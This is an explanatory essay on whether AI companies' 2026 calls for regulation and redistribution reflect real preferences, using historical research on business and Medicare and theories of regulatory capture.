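# When AI companies genuinely support binding regulation and redistribution

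## The question and the background it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) play a large part in the politics of regulating it. Some of their leaders warn that the technology could escape human control, and ask governments for laws to prevent that. The same companies employ lobbyists, draft bills and negotiate the terms of bills written by others. Anthropic and OpenAI have also suggested ways to share AI's gains with the public. Legislators, rival firms, campaigners and the companies' own employees disagree about how seriously to take this support for regulation and redistribution. A company may want the policies it supports, but it may also be trying to soften the rules, shift costs onto competitors or prevent laws it would like less.

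The puzzle was especially clear on November 30, 2026. That day Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the labs. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Within hours, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation." *Top AI builders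 are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gathered these statements and concluded, "Maybe we should believe them."

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Companies can lobby for a rule as well as against one, and POGO notes that some of these companies favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore too sweeping when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." But a company that asks for a law usually wants a say in its text. Anthropic had drafted its own bill, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks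 backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company was on the defensive when the draft leaked in October.

### The companies and what they sell

Seven companies matter most here, and they make their money in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, which customers can use but not download. Google does the same with its Gemini models, and also rents out cloud computing and designs its own chips. Microsoft develops models too, but its larger AI business is renting out cloud computing. Meta has long published *open weights*, the numerical values that make up a trained model, which anyone can download, alter and run. SpaceX makes the Grok models, through a business that began as a separate company, xAI. Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry uses. Laws often single out the companies that train the most capable models as *frontier developers*, and identify them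 by the computing power they use and sometimes by revenue.

A company's business offers a first guess at its position on regulation. Nvidia benefits from any new model that increases demand for chips, whoever develops it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Dreamforce conference in September 2026, "We don't need any new laws," in the same keynote at which Amodei had argued for slowing down (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Two months earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations had opposed "premature restrictions on open models" by signing Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorted the signatories by trade into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software firms and venture funds. All the model developers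 that signed already published their weights.

The dispute over open weights bears directly on safety law. The signatories concede that once a developer releases weights, they are "beyond the original developer's control." Anthropic could therefore obey a rule ordering developers to withdraw or repair a dangerous model, but a publisher of open weights could not. Amodei has argued for years that powerful open models are harder to control for this reason. The argument may well be right, but it also favors the kind of product that Anthropic sells.

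Still, a company's business model gives only a rough idea of which policies it will support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, though both sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. SpaceX's AI arm joined an alliance that Nvidia set up to defend open models, and less than two months later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, backed the direction of Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Microsoft signed the letter, and its AI chief now says regulation is unavoidable. These positions are compatible, because a company can want tests for the most powerful systems and freedom for the rest. But they show that nobody can infer a company's view of one law from its view of another.

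### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and redistribution

A *binding* rule is one that a company must follow by law, with an enforcer and penalties. A *voluntary commitment* has no enforcer or penalties, and the company writes it, interprets it and can drop it when it becomes expensive. On September 29, 2026, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. By early December, VandeHei and Allen still reported "no new laws, no real enforcement." OpenAI's November proposal falls somewhere between a binding rule and a voluntary commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a set of limits for the labs to agree on, but an agreement among labs binds no one until a government writes it into law.

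The distinction matters most in a race. A company that holds back while its rivals continue loses ground, so it may want the law to require everyone to take a step that it won't take far alone. Amodei makes this case explicitly: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of the proposed wait on itself, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap is consistent with a company that fears losing ground by waiting alone, but also with one that likes to be seen asking for more than it does.

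A rule called mandatory may still not bind companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models before their release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. A company gives up far less by supporting this kind of test than by supporting one that could block a release.

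Rules also differ in purpose. A *safety rule* governs how a company builds, tests and releases AI. *Redistribution* moves income or ownership from AI companies and their investors to the public, through taxes, transfers or public shareholdings. Executives often propose both together. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and separately for capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. However, wage insurance would cost AI companies money only if they were required to fund it.

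In the public policy agenda it published that month, OpenAI (2026) names three state safety laws that it supports. But on economic questions, it commits only to working on a plan that "contemplates" tax modernization and public wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that could hold shares in AI companies.

A company can sincerely support safety regulation but not redistribution, or the reverse. Suppose its founders believe that a careless rival could cause a disaster. A testing law that covers every developer would make the disaster less likely, and because rivals must comply too, the company would keep most of its competitive position. A tax on its profits would cost the company money without making the disaster less likely. On the other hand, an executive who thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, but who worries about public anger over lost jobs, might gladly give up a share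 of the profits to keep control of what to build and when to release it. So even proof that a company sincerely supports safety law is weak evidence of its attitude to taxes.

### Preemption

The term *preemption* comes up in nearly every American dispute over AI law. It means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal *floor* sets minimum requirements and lets states add stricter ones, while a *ceiling* bars stricter state rules.

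Suppose a state gives developers three days to report a serious safety incident, and Congress then passes a law that gives them thirty. The three-day deadline still applies if the federal law is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules. If the law is a ceiling, it overrides the state deadline, and developers in that state have thirty days to report, a weaker requirement than before. A company that says it supports a federal AI law could therefore be asking for more regulation or less, depending on the law's preemption clause.

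Companies that favor preemption usually complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. They have a point, since a developer that serves the whole country may face dozens of different definitions and deadlines, and a single standard could save it money without making anyone less safe. But the effect of preemption depends on how strict the single standard is and whether one exists at all. A Senate draft in 2025 would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI moves too fast for a ban that long, and that it could leave regulators with no active oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI's June 2026 agenda takes a middle position. It supports preempting state laws on frontier safety once a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place, but leaves open who decides what counts as comprehensive. Democrats take control of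 both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh's slogan for the rules to come is "a federal floor, not a ceiling."

### Four explanations of corporate support

Research on business and politics suggests four reasons why a company might back rules that bind it. *Regulatory capture* is regulation that an industry has shaped to serve itself at the public's expense. *Accommodation* is support for a law the company dislikes, because it expects a worse one otherwise. A *cross-class alliance* joins some employers and some workers behind a policy that other employers oppose. *Interest alignment* occurs when a law that serves the public also leaves the company better off, in its own judgment, than no law would.

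Anthropic's call for legislation shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called it obvious "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs and small developers cannot. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The call also fits accommodation. In June the federal government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies complained that such improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and that they wanted formal rules instead. Amodei himself describes interest alignment,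 in which commercial competition drives a race to the bottom and a law would free every developer from it. If labor unions joined Anthropic in a campaign for wage insurance while other technology firms fought it, that would be a cross-class alliance.

A company can support regulation for several reasons at once. Its founder may fear a disaster, see that the law would burden smaller rivals more, and prefer a statute to a president's unpredictable decisions.

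People within a company also want different things, and OpenAI is the best documented case. Its president, Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). The group has spent millions against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Meanwhile, OpenAI employees gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, Inc. (2026) reported. OpenAI disowns the super PAC, stating in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Yet the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised the group when it was starting up, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

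Staff pressure seems able to change a company's position. Transformer describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC. Employees had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks the company had dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one. Later that year, OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, puts the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. The company's leaders do not fully agree with each other either. Twelve days before he and Brockman published their joint proposal, Altman said that the two of them differ on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep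 Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Legislators often have to judge what a company's support for a bill means. The current Congress has at least 99 bills that relate to AI, by a count that POGO cites, and the companies know far more than any member does about what the technology can do and what a given rule would cost. If a company supports a required test that it would have to pay for, and it would fight a useless one, its support is good evidence that the test is workable. Support can also be a bargaining move, in which case the company would probably accept more than it is offering, and the legislator should ask for it. Or it can be a warning that the bill contains something the company wants and the public does not. A legislator who is too trusting may pass a law that protects the largest labs from competition, and one who is too cynical may kill a good law because the companies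 supported it.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI in the Senate Commerce Committee. A senator in those talks could have taken OpenAI's support as a sign that the emerging deal was practical or that OpenAI feared what the next Congress might write, or as a reason to reread the preemption clause.

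## Stated support and real preference

A company genuinely supports a law if it would rather have that law than no new law. How it ranks those two options is its *real preference*, whatever it says in public. Legislators seldom offer it that choice. Usually the company is comparing one bill with another that might pass instead, and it can honestly call the milder bill an improvement while wishing that neither existed.

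"No new law" means keeping the rules already in force, which may be substantial. An AI developer that has to obey several state safety laws might want a federal ceiling because it would cancel them. The developer would genuinely support the federal law, but as a way to reduce regulation. Genuine support also doesn't have to be public-spirited. A company that wants a licensing rule because it would ruin smaller competitors still genuinely supports the rule. The definition distinguishes companies that want a law from those that only tolerate it, whatever their motives.

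The political scientists Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, called the difficulty of telling stated support from real preference the "problem of preferences." They were writing about American employers and the welfare state, where some scholars had taken employers' endorsements of social programs as proof that employers wanted those programs. Hacker and Pierson point out that people in politics anticipate one another's actions. An employer who expects to lose will ask for the best result still within reach, so the request may reflect the odds more than what the employer wants. They call a position formed this way an *induced* or *strategic* preference.

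Hacker and Pierson's diagram places six policies on a line from left to right: A0, A1, A2, B2, B1, B0. Actor A likes A0 best and likes each policy less the further right it lies. Actor B has the opposite ranking. Suppose Congress considers only B1 and B2, A campaigns for B2, and Congress passes it. A prefers A0, A1 and A2 to B2, but Congress never considered them. Anyone who studies only that fight will miss this and conclude that A supported the law and defeated B. Both bills came from B's end of the line, and Hacker and Pierson would ask how the choice had narrowed to those two. If A is an AI company and A0 means no law, its press release praising B2 shows only that it dislikes B2 less than B1.

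### Backing a law to avoid a stricter one

A developer that would prefer no new law may still back a weak one to reduce the risk of a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that no new law is worth 100 to the developer, a weak law 90 and a strong law 60. If the developer fights every bill, it gets the strong law with probability *p* and no law otherwise, which is worth 60*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 40*p*, on average. If it backs the weak law and that law passes, it gets 90. This is more than 100 − 40*p* when *p* is above 25 percent, so backing the weak law is then the better choice.

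The developer's support for the weak law is accommodation. The developer's lobbyists oppose the weak law when the strong one has a 20 percent chance of passing and testify for it when that chance is 30 percent, but in both cases the developer would rather have no law.

Suppose the weak law is worth 105 to a second developer, perhaps because it would restrain a reckless rival. This developer would back the weak law even if the strong one had no chance of passing. When the strong law has a 30 percent chance, both developers make the same statements, so reading those statements more closely can't tell them apart. They behave differently only when the strong law is unlikely to pass.

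A legislator can also use these numbers to work out how far to push the first developer. If the strong law has an even chance of passing, fighting on is worth 80 to the developer, so it should accept any compromise worth more than 80, including bills much stricter than the one it is endorsing.

All this assumes that endorsing a weak law does not make the strong one more likely. But if a company backs a weak bill and the bill fails, its concession that regulation is needed may help supporters of the strong law. Suppose the weak bill has a 50 percent chance of passing with the developer's support and no chance without it, and that if it fails after the developer has backed it, the chance of the strong law rises from 30 to 60 percent. Backing the weak bill is then worth 83 on average, and staying silent is worth 88. So a company may stay silent about a bill even if it would gladly accept that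 bill as a compromise.

### Other reasons to misstate a preference

Broockman (2012) puts accommodation first in a longer list in *The "Problem of Preferences"*. His modern example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. Many drug companies supported the act in exchange for concessions, though they appear not to have wanted it even with those concessions.

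People also trade support for access. Political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, give much more to members of the majority party in Congress. When the majority changes, the donations shift to the new majority party. The donors are paying to get a hearing, since it is hard to believe that they have all changed their minds about who deserves to win. An AI company might likewise endorse a bill so that the sponsors keep consulting it as they write the next draft.

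Or they may be thinking about the politics a law will create. The designers of Social Security, the federal pension program, financed it with a deduction from workers' pay. Some of them did not favor this method as policy but expected people who had paid in to defend the program.

A preference can also be stronger than it looks. In 2010, liberal Democrats threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance plan, although they preferred the act without one to the existing system. Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale and Broockman's main opponent in this debate, compares the tactic to haggling over a car, where a buyer who hides their enthusiasm may get a lower price or a longer warranty.

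Broockman adds in a footnote that people also say things because their voters or members want to hear them. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) seems to have done so in early 1965, when it urged its members to keep fighting Medicare while it supported a compromise in Congress. An AI company's audiences include employees who worry about safety and investors who worry about growth, and it may tell them different things about the same bill.

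### The case of Medicare

Some evidence suggests that business helped to create Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans over 65. Many pro-business Republicans voted for the final bill. John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, had devised one of its main parts, the voluntary insurance for doctors' visits now called Part B. Wilbur Mills, a Democrat whom business trusted, added it to the bill. In February 1965, M. E. Feary, whom Broockman identifies as the supervisor of employee benefits at the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), wrote to Byrnes listing five features of the plan that industry could strongly support. In a 2006 article, Swenson took the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted and that Medicare was hardly a defeat for business.

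Broockman examined the papers of NAM, the US Chamber of Commerce, Byrnes and Mills, along with President Johnson's recorded calls. He found that the same business groups had fought Medicare in any form until a few months before the letter. NAM filed its members' comments on Medicare under "Taxation," since a payroll tax would fund the program. The minutes of a May 1963 NAM committee meeting record the view that the issue "cannot logically be discussed on the merits." In September 1964, NAM told its field staff to get businesses everywhere to write to Congress opposing Medicare.

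The Democrats won the November 1964 election in a landslide that brought 69 first-term Democrats into the House. Their majority on Ways and Means, the committee that would write the bill, grew from 15–10 to 17–8. Three weeks after the election, NAM told a meeting of corporate leaders that it could rely on only two members of the committee to oppose Medicare. It urged its own members to back Byrnes's alternative so that, if Medicare was inevitable, they could "at least" argue for separate financing. Public positions changed quickly.

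| Who | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | 1962: a federal program is "not needed and therefore undesirable" | November 1964: members should back Byrnes's voluntary plan |
| Karl Schlotterbeck, US Chamber of Commerce | January 1964: "we do not need social security medicine" | May 1965: some retired people do have trouble paying, so Congress should raise their cash benefits |
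| Leslie Dikovics, Council of State Chambers of Commerce | January 1964: a "substantial portion of the aged are already covered" | May 1965: old people who cannot pay should have "full and complete medical care" |
| John Byrnes | 1962: further changes are "not necessary" | January 1965: "Opposition to Medicare is not enough" |

This background changes how Feary's letter reads, because each of its five points compares Byrnes's plan with the administration's, and none compares it with leaving things as they were. Broockman likens the letter to a patient's note asking the dentist for a less painful root canal, which doesn't show that the patient enjoys root canals.

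Byrnes's own papers are the most direct evidence. In 1963 Byrnes wanted to expand an existing program of state aid for the elderly poor to "postpone or frustrate" the larger one. In February 1964 a committee aide working with Byrnes scolded Republicans who had introduced more generous bills, calling the bills "at least an implied admission that existing laws are inadequate." The aide feared that a concession would make the strong law more likely, as in the second calculation above. After the election, staying silent could protect little. Byrnes recalled in a 1967 interview that Medicare was coming anyway, and compared it to a truck already on the road and "all gassed up."

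The tactic backfired. On March 2, 1965, the committee was considering three rival plans: the administration's hospital insurance, Byrnes's voluntary insurance, and a state program for the poor proposed by the American Medical Association (AMA) to head off Medicare. Mills proposed to pass all three. One witness said that Byrnes "just sat there with his mouth open." According to the minutes, Byrnes struggled to argue against a bill that contained the ideas he had been promoting. The AMA had spent more than $900,000 on advertisements saying the administration's plan was inadequate, and the result was a much larger plan. The developer's worst outcome in the worked example was the strong law, whereas Byrnes and the AMA got the strong law with their own substitutes added to it.

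Broockman also compares what Mills told different audiences. In November 1965, after Medicare had passed, Mills toured Arkansas chambers of commerce and claimed credit for one law after another, but left out Medicare, the most famous. He evidently did not expect business to be grateful for it. The evidence on what Mills told elderly audiences is weaker, because Broockman's examples are meetings of the Kiwanis and Lions clubs, which are general service clubs that include many local businesspeople.

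### Tracing a position over time

Broockman draws a general method from this case, which is to find a moment when the incentives changed and check whether the stated position changed with them. If it did, the position was probably tactical. A researcher can also apply the same test at a single point in time by comparing what someone says to different audiences.

Broockman prefers this to two other methods. Hacker and Pierson would use theory to work out an actor's interests before looking at what the actor says. Broockman objects that scholars cannot agree on what employers' interests were, let alone on what employers believed they were. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi proposed looking at who initiated a policy, on the assumption that initiators want it. But opponents of federal health insurance initiated both Medicare Part B and the program for the poor that became Medicaid. The same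 caution applies to AI companies that write their own bills, as Anthropic did in 2026, since a company might write a bill because it wants it passed or because it wants to displace someone else's.

Tracing employers' positions works well for Medicare because the economy they faced in March 1965 was much the same as in October 1964, and only the vote count was different. Broockman contrasts this with the Great Depression, which may have altered employers' interests and their political power at the same time, making it hard to tell which of the two changed their positions.

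In this respect AI in 2026 is more like the Depression. A company that asks for stricter rules after an election may be adjusting to the new Congress, but it may also have tested a new model in the same months and found the results alarming. In June 2026, five months before Democrats won control of Congress, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing. The timing is some evidence that the request was sincere, though a company can also adjust to a result it expects.

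### Who speaks for business

Mizruchi (2019), in *Corporations and the American Welfare State*, describes the belief that business is hostile to the welfare state as one of the most widely held views about American political life. Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, argues that this view has misled scholars, who take a national association's official position, assume that its members share it, and dismiss any sign of support as camouflage. Swenson finds business deeply divided over health care, with much real support among large corporations.

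The argument has some force against Broockman's main sources. NAM in the early 1960s had what Swenson calls a "Birchite streak," after the far-right John Birch Society, and big companies did not necessarily follow NAM's politics. Swenson also says that Feary was not speaking officially for NAM. The letter presents its conclusion as what Feary "personally" believed.

Some large employers also stood to gain from Medicare. Carmakers were paying for retired workers' health insurance, and in July 1964 United Auto Workers staff wrote a memo on how much the three biggest might save. On Swenson's account, a company can pretend to support a law it dislikes, but an association can also oppose a law that many of its members would welcome or at least not mind.

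Companies sometimes find it useful to negotiate over a bill in their own name while a trade association attacks it. In 2009 health insurers paid for advertisements in which the US Chamber of Commerce attacked the reform bill then before Congress. Swenson reads this as pressure for better terms, because the insurers were worried about weak penalties for people who failed to buy insurance. A legislator who took the advertisements at face value would have thought the insurers more hostile to the bill than they were.

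Broockman (2019) replied in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, applying the same test to Swenson's evidence. Thirty-seven state manufacturers' associations had endorsed a 1965 statement to Congress that raised no objection to Medicare's basic design. Swenson took their silence as a sign that NAM did not represent manufacturers. But one of the 37, the Illinois association, had told Congress in January 1964 that Medicare was "socialistic legislation" and that nobody needed it. Swenson had also cited the state chambers of commerce that did not sign the 1965 statement for which Dikovics spoke. Broockman searched state newspapers and the congressional record and found no evidence that any of these 22 chambers had supported Medicare.

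The argument over General Motors (GM) is harder to judge. In the 1967 interview, Byrnes recalled hearing from big business that, in the long run, "Maybe we might come out better." Swenson cites this as support. Broockman thinks the remark probably refers to GM alone, and stresses the "maybe." He adds that GM could have been playing down its objections to Medicare so that Byrnes would concentrate on fighting a labor bill that threatened it more. That is possible but speculative, and explaining away every friendly remark like this would make it impossible to identify sincere supporters, however many there are.

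Broockman and Swenson also disagree about what a January 1965 NAM survey shows. Broockman had first described it as showing almost unanimous opposition to Medicare among members. NAM reported that 36 percent were against it but gave no figure for those in favor. Broockman argues that NAM would not have reported strong opposition if the other 64 percent had been supporters. Swenson (2019), in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange*, suspects that NAM left out a number it found embarrassing. Broockman also cites a separate survey in which business owners and managers were less favorable than the general public, but Swenson thinks its results are consistent with up to a third of them being in favor. Neither survey shows that business opposed Medicare almost unanimously or that business as a whole wanted it.

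Swenson has a better point about the plan that NAM endorsed. If business was trying to keep the program small, Byrnes's bill was an odd choice. It covered drugs, outpatient care and nursing homes, and experts expected about 90 percent of retired people to enroll. The administration's bill covered only hospital care. But Byrnes would have paid for his program from general revenue and enrollees' premiums, without a new payroll tax. An employer could easily prefer a large program on those terms to a smaller one that raised its labor costs, and still want neither. Likewise, the "weak" law in the worked example is the one that costs the company less, and it may not be the weaker one from the public's point of view. An AI company might prefer an expensive, taxpayer-funded government testing center to a short statute that made the company liable for damage.

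In *Business Interests and the Shape of the U.S. Welfare State* (2019), the historian Chapin comments on the exchange and largely sides with Swenson. She writes that trade associations that fought reform often lacked strong support from their members, and that "business" was never one group with one interest. Part of her evidence is that insurance companies disagreed about how to respond to Medicare, and that Blue Cross, the network of nonprofit hospital insurers, obtained a role in running it.

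The exchange leaves Broockman's account of NAM and the Chamber mostly intact. The groups opposed Medicare, lost an election and changed their testimony, and the records of their meetings explain why. But the exchange does not establish what individual companies wanted, and how many large firms quietly favored Medicare remains unknown. Broockman conceded in 2012 that the two associations might not represent all businesses. Swenson denies saying that Medicare needed business support to pass, and calls facts about economic interests an "indispensable complement" to what companies say. So both would look at a company's interests and its statements together, though Broockman trusts the interests less.

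Swenson is much more confident about Sweden, where the employers' confederation opened its whole archive, including confidential minutes and the diaries of a former chief executive. Swenson concluded from these records that employers had been content with the social insurance laws that the labor movement thought it was winning from them. Few researchers get such access, and outsiders studying AI companies mostly have public statements, leaks and lobbying records. They should at least keep track of who is speaking. OpenAI disowns a super PAC that its president helps to fund, and a trade group's testimony may likewise be a poor guide to what each of its members wants.

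### When companies come to accept a law

Companies often speak well of a law years after it passes. Hacker and Pierson, citing the political scientist David Vogel, warn against inferring that these companies wanted the law all along. Employers who lost may see no prospect of repeal, because American institutions make laws hard to undo, and a company gains little by complaining about a statute it has to live with. Companies may also have softened the law after it passed, while regulators were writing the detailed rules, so that what they now accept is milder than the law they fought.

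The companies may also have changed their minds. Rules that looked ruinous sometimes turn out to cost little, and companies reorganize around them and even find ways to profit. Blue Cross plans processed Medicare claims for the government. In a 1992 interview that Chapin quotes, a vice president of their national association guessed that this work brought in about $200 million a year and said, "That's not chicken feed." The money gave the plans a good reason to like Medicare in 1992, but it is much weaker evidence about the politics of 1965, when nobody could be sure how the program would work.

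An AI developer that fights a state safety law and praises it three years later could fit any of these descriptions. To learn whether the developer wanted the law, a researcher would have to look at what it said and did before the vote, preferably before the outcome looked certain.

A law can even change which companies are in the industry, because some close or leave while those it suits grow. A survey of AI developers ten years after a strict licensing law would find broad support for licenses, partly because developers that could not get one would no longer be in the industry.

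## Regulatory capture: rules that serve the regulated

If a law will drive some companies out of an industry, the ones that expect to survive have a reason to support it. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory on motives like this one. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

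Stigler asked why the oil industry had import quotas instead of a cash subsidy. The quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, yet the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, while quotas could reserve the gains for refiners already in business.

Stigler's wider argument starts from the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors or fix prices. It can also use it to suppress substitutes for its product and promote goods that people buy along with it. Butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine and promote bread. Since newcomers soon take a share of any subsidy, Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control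 entry.

Industries win these favors even though the public loses more than the industry gains. Each voter loses only a little from any one policy, too little to justify the effort of learning about it. The industry has far more at stake, and it can offer a political party votes and money. A politician who refuses every such request makes determined enemies, and cannot win office on the votes of people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards.

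Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler also examined state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads' average haul was longer, so trucks threatened them less. A similar test of occupational licensing gave much weaker results.

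None of this shows that industries acquire regulation "as a rule," and an essay in ProMarket lists that overclaim first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version defended by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hamper competition. Large drug companies cope with the cost of federal drug approval far better than small ones do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Neither fact proves that the industry wrote the rules, or that the public would be better off without them.

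### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few politicians would vote for a rule that its supporters defended as a way to keep out competitors. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules pass anyway. Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit. Industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that Yandle's office would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

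Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" takes its name from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the bars are their competition. The Baptists give politicians a reason for the laws that they can state in public. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when they addressed a widespread public concern.

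The Baptists may have been right even if the theory is true. If Sunday drinking did serious harm, the law did good no matter who profited from it. The theory also provides no way to tell which kind of supporter a given company is, and one company can be both, as Anthropic may be when it warns about open models.

### Strict rules that cost rivals more

A company can gain by supporting a strict law that burdens its competitors more, a tactic economists call *raising rivals' costs*. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in testing, audits and legal advice. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, and 40 percent for a rival with $50 million, which may well close as a result.

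But the large company has also paid $20 million, so it gains from the law only if it earns back more than that. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs over $100 million in new sales. If two rivals with $50 million in sales each closed and all their customers moved to the large company, it would only break even. The law gives it no advantage over a competitor that also has $10 billion in sales. So a company has the strongest motive to support such a law when it faces many small competitors, or a few that it expects to grow fast.

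An exemption for small developers removes the effect. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the large company pays $20 million and the small rival pays nothing. Laws on frontier AI commonly include such an exemption, based on computing power or revenue. In Stigler's account, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which is a reason to expect these exemptions. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

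The exemption works less well for a company just below the threshold. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in sales takes on the whole $20 million cost. At the same profit margin, it would need about $600 million in sales to make as much profit as it did just below the threshold. It might limit its growth to stay exempt, or sell itself to a larger company, and either would benefit the companies already above the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, it also covers smaller companies as chips get cheaper.

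Size is also the wrong basis for exempting publishers of open weights, because they cannot obey an order to withdraw a model however much they spend. Meta is far too large for a small-developer exemption. If a withdrawal rule led Meta to stop publishing its weights, start-ups that build on its models would lose their supply of new ones, even though the law never applied to them.

Publishers of open models can also ask for an exemption, which *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) treats as another way to escape regulation. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems except in certain sensitive uses. Meta calls its Llama models open source, although critics dispute the label. Closed labs can therefore say the exemption favors Meta, and Meta can say that leaving it out favors them. Both may be right,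 but legislators still have to decide how dangerous open models are.

### Weak rules that keep out strict ones

An industry can also gain from a law that requires very little of it. In the earlier worked example, the developer practiced accommodation by backing a weak law to reduce the risk of a strong one. The result is capture if the company's influence leaves the public with a worse law than it would otherwise have had.

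American railroads are an early example. According to Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), which draws on the historian Gabriel Kolko, they resisted federal regulation until their executives saw that it was coming, then worked to shape it. Kolko judged the resulting 1887 law conservative, though the public thought it radical.

Cigarette companies benefited from federal regulation in 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer, and governments at every level faced calls to restrict cigarette marketing. Congress required a warning on each pack and, in return, barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) adds that the warnings helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had known the risk. In 1970 the companies accepted a ban on broadcast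 advertising. The ban also ended broadcasters' obligation to carry free anti-smoking messages, which were affecting viewers more than the cigarette advertisements were.

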